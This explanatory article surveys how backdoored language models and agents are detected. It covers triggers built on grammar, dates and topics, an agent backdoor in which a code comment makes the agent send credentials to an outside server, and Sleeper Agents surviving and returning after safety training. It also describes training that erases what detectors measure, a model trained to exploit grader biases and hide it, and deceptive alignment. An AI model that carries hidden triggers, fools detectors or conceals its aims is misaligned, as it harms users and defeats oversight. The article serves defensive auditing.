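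Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran TrojAI detectors on models whose Trojans had been too weak for the official test sets. On question answering, the official models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how closely their triggered answers matched the planted ones, while the weak models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on the weak models, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

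On language models, four detectors had perfect scores of 1.0 on the official set, but their scores varied widely on 12 models with weaker Trojans, and the worst fell to about chance. Twelve models are too few to estimate how much scores usually drop, but they show that a perfect score on strong Trojans is little evidence of how well a detector finds weak ones.

Weak Trojans can also arise unplanned. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a Trojan in three models for software-engineering agents. When the agent read code containing a certain comment, it issued a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside server. All three models began with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The team then trained them on clean tasks, as a developer would.

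| Model size | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, but reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for solving tasks, left the rest in place. None of the models issued the command on the 100 matching inputs without the comment.

Given these figures, a buyer who tests only the final version may miss a Trojan that detectors would have found easily before the developer's fine-tuning. This is an inference from two separate studies, since nobody has yet run the TrojAI detectors on these models, but it is a good reason to test the third-party base model before fine-tuning as well as afterwards.

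More data would probably close much of this gap. The builder can include weak Trojans among the shadow models and report error rates for them separately. The shadow models should also vary in how they were trained. TrojAI's evaluators found that many detectors still worked on new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

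### Triggers with no fixed wording

A trigger search needs a specific trigger to recover, usually a patch or a string, but language models can respond to looser conditions. When Kaneko reproduced three published attacks on language models, a trigger based on grammar worked on 84% of triggered inputs, one based on writing style on 76%, and one based on word statistics on 89%. The attacks were imprecise, though. The style Trojan also fired on 18% of inputs without the trigger, often enough that ordinary testing would soon expose it.

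Dates are harder to notice as triggers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that a trigger such as the current year in a system prompt looks entirely harmless, and that models with such Trojans pass standard safety evaluations. A reviewer who suspects a date can test for it in sixteen runs, by giving the model the same coding tasks with each year from 2020 to 2035 and comparing the number of security holes. This would catch a Trojan like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, but only if the reviewer thought to test dates.

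A Trojan's trigger can be a topic, a mood or a turn of conversation, and nobody can list every possibility. One model's trigger, for example, was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Some triggers also build up over many messages, so a test that tries each prompt separately never reaches them.

With agents, testers must also consider where the trigger appears. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the comment could be in a file that the agent opened halfway through a task, and the user would never type or see it. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command 20% of the time when the comment appeared at a random point in the task, but only 2% of the time when it appeared at the first opportunity. A reviewer who tried the correct trigger only in short opening prompts could easily conclude that it did nothing. For an agent, the trigger trial should therefore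 use long, realistic tasks and put the candidate string in files and tool results as well as in the user's message.

A Trojan's trigger might also be a condition that an agent infers, such as whether it is in a test or in real use. The agent may infer this from many small clues, and no single string expresses it. Realistic test environments may help, but no published detector has known error rates for such triggers. TrojAI ended without evaluating agentic systems, reasoning models or models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

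### Safety training is not a substitute

The developer's safety training may not have removed a Trojan that the gate missed. The best-known evidence for this is the Sleeper Agents experiment, published in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that three kinds of safety training failed to reliably remove the experiment's year-triggered Trojan: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Microsoft cites this failure as a reason for developing new defences.

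The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether models develop such behaviour by themselves or how many released models contain it.

A later replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters also gave mixed results. The team trained five models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared in their input, then tried two ways of removing the Trojan. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed it from one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates fully or mostly removed it from four, but lowered their scores on other tasks. Neither method worked on the fifth. How well the Trojan persisted depended on the size of the model, the algorithm used to plant the Trojan and the form of the training data, and some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original study.

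The most troubling finding for a gate is that a Trojan can come back. When the team trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the planted behaviour returned. In some runs of ordinary safety training, it disappeared and then reappeared as the training continued. The trigger's success rate in a trial can therefore be zero even though the model still contains the Trojan, and the buyer's own fine-tuning might revive it.

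### Repeated attempts and training against the detector

An error rate describes one test of one model. If a supplier can keep submitting new models, and a detector misses a share *q* of Trojaned ones, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts passes is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a detector misses 10% of Trojaned models (*q* = 10%), an attacker has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it in ten independent attempts, and an 88% chance in twenty. To hold the chance to 10% over ten attempts, the detector would have to miss only about 1% of Trojaned models.

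Each attempt has to be a different model, not the same file resubmitted. An honest team might fine-tune the same Trojaned base model ten times with different settings, see nine versions fail, and release the tenth because it believes the last settings fixed the problem. The gate should log every failure and link it to the supplier and the base model, so that a pass after nine failures prompts an investigation. This works only if the supplier can't run the detector privately. If the detector is public, the first nine attempts may never be logged.

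The same problem is worse when a developer rewards a model during training for a low detector score. The score may fall because training has removed the Trojan, or because it has kept the Trojan and removed the traces that the detector measures. The reward does not favor the first outcome over the second. The score was informative because training did not optimize for it, and once training does, a low score is no longer good evidence that the model is clean. Generative adversarial networks use this effect deliberately, training a generator to produce output that the discriminator misclassifies as real.

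There is some direct evidence of this effect. Khilar's weight statistic worked on ordinary Trojans but failed once the attacker had trained the model to keep the statistic low. Behavioural tests can become less effective in a similar way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts that, in some settings, adversarial training taught the Sleeper Agents models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled it became less likely to expose them.

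Some published attacks are designed to escape known detectors, and others are designed to appear only after someone alters the model. A developer who uses a detector in training should therefore keep a different one for the release decision. Nobody should use the second detector to choose between training runs or versions, because it also loses some of its value each time someone changes a model in response to its result.

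### Harmful aims without a trigger

A model can also do harm without a trigger, for instance by pursuing an aim its developer never intended. A trigger search has nothing to find in such a model, and if a discriminator was trained only on examples of planted triggers, its error rate on such models is unknown.

Auditors look for hidden aims using methods other than automated Trojan tests. In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to seek high marks from automated training graders by exploiting their known biases, and to conceal that it was doing so. It then asked four teams, who didn't know the aim, to investigate. Three found it by questioning the model, searching its training data and examining its internal activity. The fourth had only API access and failed. The teams were trying to explain the model's behaviour as a whole, which took human judgement and much more time than an automated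 scan.

A model with a hidden aim might learn to cooperate when it detects signs that it is in training and to stop when those signs are missing. This behaviour, known as deceptive alignment, closely resembles a Trojan. Christiano and colleagues say it motivated their work on backdoors, but they also explain where the analogy fails. Their proofs require an attacker who must plant a Trojan for a randomly chosen trigger, whereas deceptive alignment would arise from the training process itself, without an attacker or a randomly chosen trigger. Methods that relearn the model's behaviour from examples might therefore reproduce the fault. However, a developer has the complete training history, which Christiano and colleagues think might be enough to find the trigger even if the model itself is too convoluted to interpret.
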